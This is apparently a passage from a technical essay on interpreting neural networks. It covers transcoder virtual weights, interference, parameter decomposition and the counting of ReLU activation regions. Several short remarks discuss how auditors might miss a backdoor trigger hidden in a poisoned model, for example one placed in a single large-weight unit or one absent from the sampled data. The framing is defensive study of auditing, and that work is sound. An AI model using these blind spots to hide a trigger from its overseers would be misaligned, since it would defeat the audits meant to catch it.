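The two rules are "if x is above 0, add x" and "if x is above 1, subtract x − 1". Together they produce an output that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, although neither rule includes this limit. People can work this out for two neurons, but not for thousands of neurons whose outputs overlap in hundreds of dimensions. Every neuron's condition in the next layer depends on the sum of these outputs, so restating that condition in terms of the original input involves all the rules of the previous layer.

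Polysemantic neurons add to the difficulty because unrelated features can open the same gate. This is the main reason to look for rules about features rather than neurons.

### Connections between features

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input and has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the MLP's. Its hidden units serve as features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given input.

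Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. Its activation is

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and its contribution to the residual stream is aᵢdᵢ. Now take a feature j in a later layer. Its pre-activation is eⱼ·x′ + bⱼ, where x′ is the residual stream at that point. Since x′ is a sum that includes aᵢdᵢ, the part of the pre-activation that comes directly from feature i is

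eⱼ·(aᵢdᵢ) = aᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The number dᵢ·eⱼ is the virtual weight between the two features. It is the same for every input, and only the activation aᵢ varies. If the virtual weight is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to the pre-activation of feature j when aᵢ is 4, and nothing when feature i is off.

Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of this procedure to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). The split works because no gate lies between the two features. After the signal leaves feature i's gate, the residual stream only adds it to other signals before it reaches feature j's gate. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) makes the same point about GPT-2 Small. Attention and normalization can still interfere, so Ameisen and colleagues hold both fixed at their values for the prompt being studied.

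Every feature still has a gate, which opens when the total contribution from earlier features, tokens and attention heads is large enough. But the condition now involves other features, which may have names. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features for producing each word's first letter, and these activated a feature for producing "DAG". Each of these steps can be read naturally as a conditional rule.

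This has two drawbacks. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders learn their features from recorded activations, so the reading does not rely on weights alone. And the rules describe the transcoder, which is a different network. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the research model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. They had left out easy prompts, on which the model was at least 80% confident.

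The replacement may also take different steps than the original model. Their transcoders let a feature contribute to the output of every later MLP, which shortens the chains people have to follow. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders confined to single layers showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer version does not show this. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such replacements use functions of a different form from the original's, which makes it hard to connect the account to the actual weights or to predict what the model will do on a different kind of text.

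### Strong connections that do nothing

Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues tried to tabulate them all and read off the rules. They found that many large virtual weights have no apparent function, a problem they call interference.

Superposition creates accidental virtual weights between features. The transcoders have up to 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each model's residual stream has far fewer dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be orthogonal. For example, three directions spread evenly in a plane have cosines of −0.5 with each other. Almost every pair of features therefore has some virtual weight between them, and with so many pairs, some of the accidental weights are large. If two features never occur together, their connection never affects the output, so training doesn't remove it.

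For example, the research model has a feature for producing the name of a game. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no obvious relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive virtual weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time. They don't regard this as proof of interference, because the sample may have missed rare texts in which the connections matter. A strong negative weight may also be what prevents two features from being active together.

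Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. After the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight makes the model's predictions slightly worse whenever it has any effect, and other paths normally outweigh it.

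This direct path from the embedding to the unembedding passes through no gate, so gating does not cause the interference. But gating does make virtual weights less informative. If a connection pushes a feature towards its threshold but not over it, the feature stays off and the push has no effect.

Large virtual weights are not always misleading. In the same tiny model, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, as expected. But nobody can tell from a weight's size whether it is misleading.

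### Correcting with data

Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference by checking which features are active together. Write Vᵢⱼ for the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and E for an average over sampled text. Their preferred measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The fraction is the average activation of feature i, weighted by the activation of feature j at each position in the text. Suppose feature j has a virtual weight of 2 from feature A and 0.3 from feature B. If A is never active when j is, its TWERA is 0. If B has an activation of 5 whenever j is active, its TWERA is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so B ranks above A despite its smaller virtual weight.

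When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. Many unrelated features dropped out. The top of the list still contained a second feature for producing game names and one about Ultimate frisbee.

The measure gives some tiny virtual weights high scores because the two features are so often active together, so the ranking can reflect the text more than the weights. It can also miss inhibition. If feature i reliably switches feature j off, the two are never active together, so the score is zero even though the connection is working.

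The correction can remove the connection an auditor is looking for. Suppose a poisoned model has a feature for its trigger word, and this feature connects strongly to one that produces gibberish. If the trigger never occurs in the sample, the product of the two activations is always zero, and the correction discards this connection along with the accidental ones. The transcoder might not even have a feature for the trigger, since it learned its features from similar text.

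Another option is to study only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them, which left 2,931 in the research model. Most connections among these features were interpretable. Features for the numbers in the question fed into features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a 6 and a 9 in the ones place, which fed into features for the answer. This explains how the model adds across many sums, but the researchers had to choose the task and run the problems to find the features.

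Turner and colleagues measured the effect of virtual weights more directly. They restated their tiny model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions, using about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss, initially about 3.3, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But that still leaves about 50 million virtual weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that a better way of scoring the weights would not help much, and that the features are the wrong units.

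The largest weights of one feature in this model are misleading about when it activates. The feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it counts how far along the text is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two effects roughly cancel. The direct weight from the line-break token is unremarkable. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on those. Turner and colleagues worked this out from the most effective weights and recorded activations.

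### Single weights and when they matter

Neurons and features are both collections of weights, so one could also look for the rule behind a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), using two transformers in which training forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero, and two ordinary, dense ones for comparison.

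They set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those places to write up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. A function might test whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a condition, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the condition held. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the condition holds brings the loss down to 2.001, the condition accounts for 90% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the condition did not hold, which should barely lower the loss. A weight passed if its condition accounted for at least 75% of the effect and the opposite condition for at most 25%. The condition also had to be false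 at least half of the time, since a condition that always holds would otherwise pass.

The stricter test repeated this on ten fresh samples of text and required a reliably good average.

| Model | Pass on the text used to write the condition | Pass reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
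| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of nonzero weights. Among the weights with the largest effects, roughly a quarter passed in the sparse models. When other language models wrote the conditions, the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The large drop between the columns is a reason to be cautious about conditions that people or models infer from examples. In a dense model, almost all of the conditions that looked right depended on the sample.

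In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Each weight has its own condition, and several of these conditions concern numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. The weights therefore apply in different cases, although the neuron's behavior looks uniform when we observe only the neuron.

These conditions cover more than the state of a gate. A weight makes no difference if the value it multiplies is zero, if its neuron stays off with or without it, or if later layers don't use the neuron's output. Removing the weight and running the model accounts for all of these cases, so the method works without any analysis of the gates. But it gives the condition only for the kind of text the researchers sampled, and they did not test other kinds.

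The researchers also stress that their method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. Nearly all the conditions concern a token and its immediate neighbours. The method could not express a condition such as "inside an open quotation", so its pass rates are probably too low for weights with more complicated roles. Sparse models are also a special case, since forcing weights to zero makes a model less capable. Turner and colleagues cite work by Drori, who found that the small circuits people extract from sparse models can misrepresent what the model does.

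### Importance in adVersarial Parameter Decomposition

Single weights in dense models rarely have a readable condition, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for more readable units. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents learned through training. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ, whose output is the direction u scaled by how much of the direction v the input contains.

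They applied VPD to a GELU transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. After decomposition, the 24 matrices they decomposed had 9,972 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, are important at each position in a text.

A subcomponent's importance at each position is a value g between 0 and 1. Multiplying the subcomponent by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is, and if g is 0, it should be possible to remove it fully or partly. During training, VPD picks such numbers for all subcomponents at once and penalizes any change in the output. Some of the numbers are random, and others come from an adversarial optimizer that searches for the most damaging combination. A separate penalty keeps the values of g low.

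VPD requires that any combination of removals be harmless, so it counts two subcomponents as important if they cancel each other. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The requirement also rules out inventing a new component for every training text and declaring it important for that text only. Such components could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but the resulting conditional rules would be a lookup table that did not apply to any new text.

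The values of g come from a second neural network, which takes the original model's hidden activations for a whole text and outputs a value for each subcomponent at each position. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this second network has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and has its own GELU gates. So VPD determines when each subcomponent matters, but it does so using a network that has not itself been interpreted and that needs activations from a real run. To describe these conditions in words, people still have to look at the texts on which the subcomponent is important.

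The resulting values are useful but approximate. Keeping only the subcomponents with g above zero raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary can also find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think that some of this is unavoidable. If a network packs many circuits into few neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise. This noise normally averages out, but an adversary can remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, so the remaining noise accumulates instead of canceling.

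### How subcomponents combine at the neurons

Even perfect importance values would not show what the important subcomponents compute together. Bushnaq and colleagues trace a computation using attributions, which multiply one subcomponent's activation by the rate at which a later one changes with it, but very different functions can have the same attributions.

Suppose two subcomponents a and b feed a single neuron, and both have the value 1. If the neuron computes ReLU(a + b), its output changes at a rate of 1 with each, so both have an attribution of 1. The rates and attributions are the same if it computes ReLU(a + b − 1). But the first neuron adds its inputs, while the second, for inputs of 0 or 1, is active only if both are present. Attributions computed with both present don't show how the neurons differ when one is missing.

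Only some parts of the network have this problem. The matrices that feed the MLP neurons, and those that produce attention queries, keys and values, receive their inputs almost linearly from earlier subcomponents. Inputs to the second matrix of each MLP first pass through the nonlinear neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope that few subcomponents interact at the neurons, since training should keep unrelated circuits apart. They suspect that the ability to remove subcomponents is also evidence of this, because if many interacted strongly, it would be hard to remove some without affecting the rest. Small groups of interacting subcomponents would be much easier to analyse than one group containing them all.

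The argument from training is reasonable for circuits that the model often uses at the same time. It is weaker for circuits that rarely or never appear together in training, since a harmful interaction between them would barely raise the training loss. An unusual prompt that activates both could produce behaviour that nobody would predict from studying each circuit separately. The argument also doesn't cover related subcomponents, because the network may rely on their interactions to perform a task.

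Bushnaq and colleagues arrange their measure of interaction strength in a matrix. Let Uᵢc be the weight with which subcomponent c feeds neuron i, and let s_c be the size of its activation multiplied by its importance. The entry for subcomponents c and c′ is then

I(c, c′) = (Σᵢ |Uᵢc||Uᵢc′| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²) × (Σ s_c s_c′ / Σ s_c²)

where the sums in the second factor run over positions in the text. Both factors equal 1 when c and c′ are the same, so each entry compares an interaction with the subcomponent's interaction with itself.

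For example, suppose c feeds three neurons with weights 2, 1 and 0, and c′ feeds the same neurons with weights 0, 1 and 2. They share only the middle neuron, so the first factor is 1/5. If c′ is important at one in ten of the positions where c is, and all their activations are equally large, the second factor is 1/10. The entry is then 0.02, which suggests we can mostly ignore c′ when we study c.

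The matrix need not be symmetric. If c pushes a neuron's pre-activation by 10 and c′ pushes it by 0.5, then c largely determines whether the gate is open, so the effect of c′ depends heavily on c, but not the other way round.

Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the matrix for the first MLP with related subcomponents next to each other. Strong interactions within groups formed blocks along the diagonal, and the few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything formed long stripes. They suspect that VPD worked badly on the second layer, which has unusually many interactions, so that layer's entries may reflect the method more than the model.

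The measure doesn't capture how much an interaction changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues say the ultimate question is whether people can interpret the interactions well enough to reverse engineer the network's algorithms, but write that "we cannot provide a real answer to it yet".

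## Activation regions: an exact description and its size

We could describe all the interactions at the neurons of a ReLU network exactly by listing every activation pattern that some input produces, along with the inputs that produce it and the affine map that the network applies to them. We could compute this list from the weights alone, and it would be correct for every input. An auditor could use it to calculate, for example, the highest score that a dangerous output reaches under each pattern, including patterns never seen in use.

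The proposal depends on gates that are either open or closed. Most current language models use GELU or Swish, where almost any change to the input changes the effective map, so there is no finite list of maps. The list for open-or-closed gates is still worth examining because it shows how much an exact account of gating would help.

### Regions and their shape

An activation region is the set of all inputs that produce the same activation pattern. A linear region is a part of input space on which the network computes a single affine function, and it may contain several activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, say that much of the literature confuses the two. Activation regions are always convex (the line segment between any two points in a region stays inside it), but linear regions need not be.

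The argument that activation regions are convex starts with the first hidden layer. Unit i is on when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, which is true on one side of a flat boundary and false on the other. A first-layer pattern specifies one side for each unit. Each side is convex, so the line segment between any two inputs with the same pattern stays on the same side of every boundary. The inputs with that pattern therefore form a convex set.

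Within one of these sets, the first layer's gates are fixed, so the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input. Each second-layer unit therefore cuts the set along another flat boundary, and both parts are again convex. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.

Because activation regions are convex, we can draw conclusions about inputs we have not tested. If two images produce the same activation pattern, so does every blend of them, and the network applies the same affine map to them all.

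### Seven regions and three linear pieces

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y), h₃ = ReLU(−y)

k₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − h₃), k₂ = ReLU(h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₃)

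output = k₁ − k₂ + k₃

One entry in the list is for the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. The layer then outputs x, y and 0, so the pre-activations in the second layer are −x + y, y and 0. The pattern requires −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. The six inequalities reduce to x > 0 and y > x. The output in this region is (−x + y) − y + 0 = −x.

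Repeating this for the other patterns gives the full list:

| Inputs | Units on in layer 1 | Units on in layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | h₂ | k₁, k₂ | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y = 0 | none | none | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y < 0 | h₃ | k₃ | −y |
| x > 0, y < 0 | h₁, h₃ | k₃ | −y |
| x > 0, y = 0 | h₁ | none | 0 |
| x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | h₁, h₂ | k₂ | −y |
| x > 0, y > x | h₁, h₂ | k₁, k₂ | −x |

Six units have 64 conceivable patterns, but only these seven are realizable. The network has three linear pieces, where the output is 0, −x or −y.

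The number of regions depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. Counting every activation region gives seven. Leaving out the two that are only half-lines gives five. A third definition counts the fewest convex pieces that fit together properly, with the function affine on each piece. This gives four, because the part where the output is −y bends around a corner and has to be cut in two. The other three definitions merge regions where the network computes the same affine function. They differ on whether a region must be connected and on how to treat its edges, but in this example each gives a count of three.

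These differences have caused mistakes. For instance, Stargalla and colleagues point out that a published algorithm by Wang counts a different kind of region than Wang claims.

### How many regions one layer has

Counting the activation regions of a network with one hidden layer is a classic geometry problem. With two inputs, each unit's boundary is a line in the plane, and the regions are the pieces these lines cut the plane into. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions by adding the lines one at a time. If there are already m lines, a new one crosses each of them at a different point. The crossings divide the new line into m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two, which adds m + 1 regions. The count therefore goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

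In n dimensions, the boundaries are hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of lines and planes. The number of regions that m of them create is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. Networks reach this maximum when their boundaries are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy this. If a layer has no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2ᵐ, so every conceivable pattern is realizable.

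Take a ReLU layer with 3,072 hidden units, as many as an MLP in GPT-2 has. The last row uses GPT-2's 768 inputs:

| Number of inputs | Regions with 3,072 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 4.8 billion |
| 10 | about 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 768 | about 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |

For comparison, physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. The layer has about 6 × 10⁹²⁴ conceivable patterns, and only about one in 10¹⁷⁶ is realizable, but listing the realizable ones is still impractical. Natural text produces far fewer patterns, at most a trillion for a trillion tokens, but we can't identify them from the weights alone.

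### Deeper networks

Depth can make the number of regions grow exponentially. Consider a layer with two units that computes

f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the output rises and falls twice. Ten such layers have 20 units in total and produce 1,024 linear pieces between 0 and 1, while a single hidden layer of 20 units with one input produces at most 21.

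Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the first layer as folding the input space so that different parts of it land on top of each other. Whatever the later layers do to one part, they also do to the others. Networks with more inputs can fold along many directions. A network with N hidden units can have at most 2ᴺ regions, because there are only 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns.

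The folding network needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions we should expect in more typical networks, and proved that the average number per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant. There is no term for depth. The result covers networks with random weights and biases that do not share weights between units. No unit's pre-activation may change too steeply with the input on average, and the biases must not concentrate too closely around particular values. The bound applies to sufficiently large cubes of input space and to networks with at least as many hidden units as inputs. With fewer units, the theorem gives only 2ᴺ.

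A network with one input is the easiest place to see why depth matters so little. As we move along the input line, we enter a new region whenever a unit switches on or off. A unit switches many times only if its pre-activation keeps crossing zero, which requires very steep or well-coordinated slopes. Random weights are unlikely to produce such slopes, and Hanin and Rolnick think ordinary training has difficulty learning them too.

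The theorem's conditions may not hold after training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in trained networks. They trained several on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts started at about N²/2, which is 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. In a harder test, networks with 96 units had to memorize random labels for random two-dimensional inputs. These networks started with about 4,608 regions and never ended with more than a small multiple of that.

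This is good evidence that trained networks have far fewer regions than the worst case, which grows exponentially with depth. But the exponent in the bound is the input dimension, so a network with few regions on a two-dimensional slice can still have an enormous number in total, as the table above shows for a single layer.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, more than the 60 units of the network with three layers of 20, so the theorem allows this network 2⁶⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁸, per unit of volume. This is no lower than the number of all conceivable patterns. For larger networks with N units and n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick suggest Nⁿ/n! as an upper estimate of the average number of regions in the whole input space. With 3,072 units and 768 inputs, this gives about 10⁷⁹⁴ regions, more than a single layer of that size can have.

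### The difficulty of counting

Stargalla and colleagues show that even counting the regions, without listing them, is hard in the worst case. For networks with one hidden layer, exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions. A fast method would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, which computer scientists consider very unlikely to exist. The proof uses networks whose boundaries all pass through one point. But for almost all weights and biases, the binomial formula gives the count immediately, so the practical obstacle for one layer is how many regions there are.

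Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-complete even with two hidden layers, so no fast method works for all networks unless P = NP. (The same question is trivial for activation regions, because there is more than one whenever a first-layer unit has a nonzero incoming weight.) The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The network's output is zero everywhere except for a small bump around each assignment that makes the formula true. For example, "(not a) and (a or b)" is true only if a is false and b is true, so the output is positive only near (0, 1). With hundreds of variables, checking for a bump can be as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

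An auditor looking for a hidden trigger faces a similar problem. The result means we should not expect a quick method that finds every such trigger in every network, though it doesn't show that trained networks hide anything this well.

Stargalla and colleagues also show that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is easy if they have one hidden layer, but coNP-complete if they have two or more. So if someone translates a network into a simpler one that people can understand, there is probably no fast way, in general, to confirm that the two agree on every input.

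For networks with n inputs and at least three hidden layers, even estimating the number of linear regions to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is NP-hard. A somewhat weaker result holds for two hidden layers. Nobody has proved such a result for one hidden layer or found a fast approximation method for it.

Counting takes little memory, however. A program can go through all 2ᴺ patterns one at a time, check whether any input satisfies the inequalities for each, and keep a running total. Each check is a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Stargalla and colleagues show that polynomial space, meaning memory that grows only moderately with the size of the network, is enough for both ways of counting activation regions and for one of the definitions based on the function. But the time needed to go through all the patterns doubles with every additional unit.

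All of these are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that take advantage of this.

### Moving from region to region

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, list regions without trying every pattern. They start from the region that contains an arbitrary input, so they don't need a dataset. Each hidden unit contributes one of the inequalities that define the region, and a linear program determines which inequalities form its sides and which are redundant. Across each side is a neighbouring region whose pattern differs in the gate of one unit. The search visits all the neighbours, then their neighbours, until it finds no new regions.

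This works for small networks. Those with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average. But a complete search was intractable for a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, trained on California housing data, and Gaines and Bi stopped it after 8 million regions.

They also proved that, for almost all weights, a region in a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of the network's width and depth. A cell in a regular grid has the same number, four for a square and six for a cube. For 768 inputs, the limit is 1,536, so in a layer of 3,072 units at least half of a region's inequalities are redundant on average.

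Any two regions are also fairly close together. If the widest of ℓ hidden layers has m units, getting from one region to any other requires crossing at most on the order of (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries, regardless of the number of inputs. In practice, the number was much smaller: for the networks with about 5 million regions, Gaines and Bi estimated that at most about 71 crossings are needed.

So we can explore the regions around a given input and see how the map changes when a single gate switches. Regions that contain training data are somewhat harder to explore, because they tended to have more neighbours than average. But short routes between regions don't help much in finding an unknown one. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, too many for people to look through, even though all are within 20 moves of each other.

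### The region around one input

Explaining a particular decision requires only one entry of the list. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, calculate that entry with a method called OpenBox. It runs the network on the input to find the gate pattern, then calculates the effective map and the inequalities that bound the region. OpenBox repeats this for every training example and adds an entry whenever the pattern is new. The entries are exact, but the list includes only regions that contain a training example.

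The partial list was short for the very small networks that Chu and colleagues studied. Two of them classified 28 × 28 pixel images of clothing. Each had ten hidden units, and therefore at most 1,024 activation patterns. The training images produced 78 patterns in the network that separated ankle boots from bags, and 23 in the one that separated coats from pullovers.

The entries reproduced the networks' predictions exactly. LIME, a popular alternative that fits a simple model to the network's outputs around an input, gave very different predictions on coats and pullovers. Chu and colleagues also found that setting the most heavily weighted pixels in an image to zero changed the prediction more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME.

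But exact maps were not always easy to read. Each map assigns a weight to every pixel, and Chu and colleagues call the weights for coats and pullovers cluttered and potentially hard to understand. An ordinary linear classifier had much clearer weights, which highlighted collars and shoulders, but it was less accurate on new images (83.9% against 86.8%). The researchers then retrained the network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero. This made its maps much easier to understand and barely changed its accuracy (86.7%). OpenBox was equally exact for both networks, so the improvement came from changing the network.

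In the constrained network, a single region contained more than 98% of the training images of coats and pullovers, so the network acted as one linear classifier on nearly all of them. This may not hold for larger networks. Chu and colleagues note that in the worst case, every training example has its own activation pattern, which makes the list of patterns as long as the dataset. The list would also lack an entry for a hidden trigger unless one of the examples contained it.

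### Shared structure

Counting regions may exaggerate the problem, because nobody needs to understand them one by one. Pascanu and colleagues made this point in 2013. The linear pieces of a deep network are not independent, since the same weights produce all of them. If they were independent, they argue, a network with so many pieces would grossly overfit (fit its training examples but fail on new ones). Instead, the network represents functions that look complicated but have an underlying structure that it can "compress" into its parameters. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that the number of linear regions can overstate how nonlinear a network effectively is.

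This objection is right about the count. Consider a network that adds up the absolute values of 768 inputs:

|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₇₆₈|

Leaving out inputs with a coordinate of exactly zero, it has 2⁷⁶⁸ regions (about 10²³¹), each with a different map. But the formula explains all of them and would be easy to find from the weights. The folding network can also be described briefly, as folding the interval in half ten times. Even in the small example by Stargalla and colleagues, the formula max(−y, min(0, −x)) is easier to understand than the table of seven regions. A large number of regions therefore doesn't show that a network is unreadable.

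The objection doesn't provide a way to find such a description for a trained network. In a layer with 3,072 units, each region's map is a sum of matrices from the same set of 3,072 matrices cᵢwᵢᵀ, so the regions share a great deal. But this only restates the weights, which are what we were trying to understand. The repetition in the folding network is also unlikely to be typical. Montúfar and colleagues found pairs of images that a unit in a trained network treats alike, but the region counts of Hanin and Rolnick suggest that trained networks do not fold their inputs repeatedly.

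Even a short list might not be readable. In a layer with GPT-2's dimensions, the map for a single region is a 768 × 768 matrix, or 589,824 numbers. The layer's two weight matrices together contain eight times as many, so a list of only eight regions would contain as many numbers as the weights it was meant to explain, even without the inequalities. To use the regions, we would need to know which differences between them matter, and the exact list doesn't include that information.

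## The polytope view: grouping regions by what they mean

If thousands of neighbouring regions have almost the same map, and the inputs in them have similar meanings, we could describe them as one group. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed such groups as the basic units of mechanistic descriptions.

Black and colleagues were dissatisfied with describing networks only by directions. In a linear network without biases, doubling a hidden layer's activations doubles all the outputs, so the class with the highest score stays the same. In a gated network, doubling them can open or close gates in later layers. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah, although the direction of the activations stayed the same. A direction may therefore keep its meaning only within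 a certain range of lengths, and they hoped polytopes would show where this range ends.

### Spline codes

Black and colleagues identify a region by its spline code, which is the activation pattern of all the units in a chosen span of layers. For example, a code for the MLPs in three layers of GPT-2 small is a list of 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 zeros and ones. The code also describes a route through these layers, since the units marked 1 pass the signal on. Black and colleagues leave open how to treat attention, which makes the regions at different text positions depend on each other.

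Two regions on either side of a boundary normally have codes that differ in one entry, so with one hidden layer, their maps differ by a single unit's matrix, cᵢwᵢᵀ. The size of this matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is |cᵢ||wᵢ|, the product of the lengths of the two weight vectors.

Suppose 1,500 units are on, and their matrices all have size 1 and are unrelated. The effective map then has size about √1,500, or 39. Switching 10 gates changes the map by a matrix of size about √10, or 3, while switching 1,000 gates changes it by one of size about 32. The Hamming distance between two inputs' codes, which is the number of entries where they differ, is then a rough measure of how differently the network treats the inputs.

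Black and colleagues expect this to hold on average, as long as no weights are "unusually large". If one unit's matrix had size 50 in the example above, switching its gate would change the map more than switching 1,000 other gates. The Hamming distance counts every gate equally, so two inputs on opposite sides of this unit's boundary could look like close neighbours.

For a single layer, we can check the condition from the weights by calculating |cᵢ||wᵢ| for every unit. This check is not enough in deeper networks, because later layers can amplify a small change. An auditor also shouldn't assume the condition holds, since someone could easily hide a trigger in a single unit with large weights.

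### Clusters of activations and codes

Black and colleagues first tested whether small parts of activation space have a single meaning even where units and directions have several. They ran InceptionV1, an image classifier, on sampled images and GPT-2 small on text from the Pile, a large text collection. They then clustered the resulting activations and looked at which images or tokens were grouped together. Most clusters had one recognizable meaning. Some InceptionV1 clusters corresponded to particular types of animal, and some GPT-2 clusters corresponded to DNA strings or specific emotional states.

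They then kept only the spline codes and clustered them by Hamming distance. The clusters still made sense. One from the early layers of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", one from the later layers contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials, and another contained references to figures and tables. The codes omit the sizes of the activations, but each entry is an inequality that the input satisfies, and thousands of inequalities together confine the input to a small region.

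This is fairly weak evidence for the polytope view. If a network gives similar inputs similar activations, as almost any theory would predict, their gates will mostly agree too. A harder test would be to take a direction with several unrelated meanings and show that each meaning belongs to its own group of regions along that direction.

Black and colleagues compared directions with clusters of codes. They extracted 64 directions from the activations in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates data as sums of a few non-negative parts. On a strong version of their view, even these directions should change meaning as they cross polytope boundaries. But the directions were largely monosemantic, meaning that the inputs most closely aligned with each one had related meanings. The team also found such directions in InceptionV1.

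Some directions therefore seem to keep their meaning across all the regions they pass through, so we can interpret them without knowing which region an input is in. We might still need regions to interpret other features, but this result makes it less plausible that regions are the basic unit for all features.

The clusters also weren't read from the weights alone. Black and colleagues found all of them by running the networks on samples, and named them by looking at the images and text inside. The weights determine which codes are possible, but the codes that pictures of dogs produce also depend on the pictures.

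### Boundaries between classes

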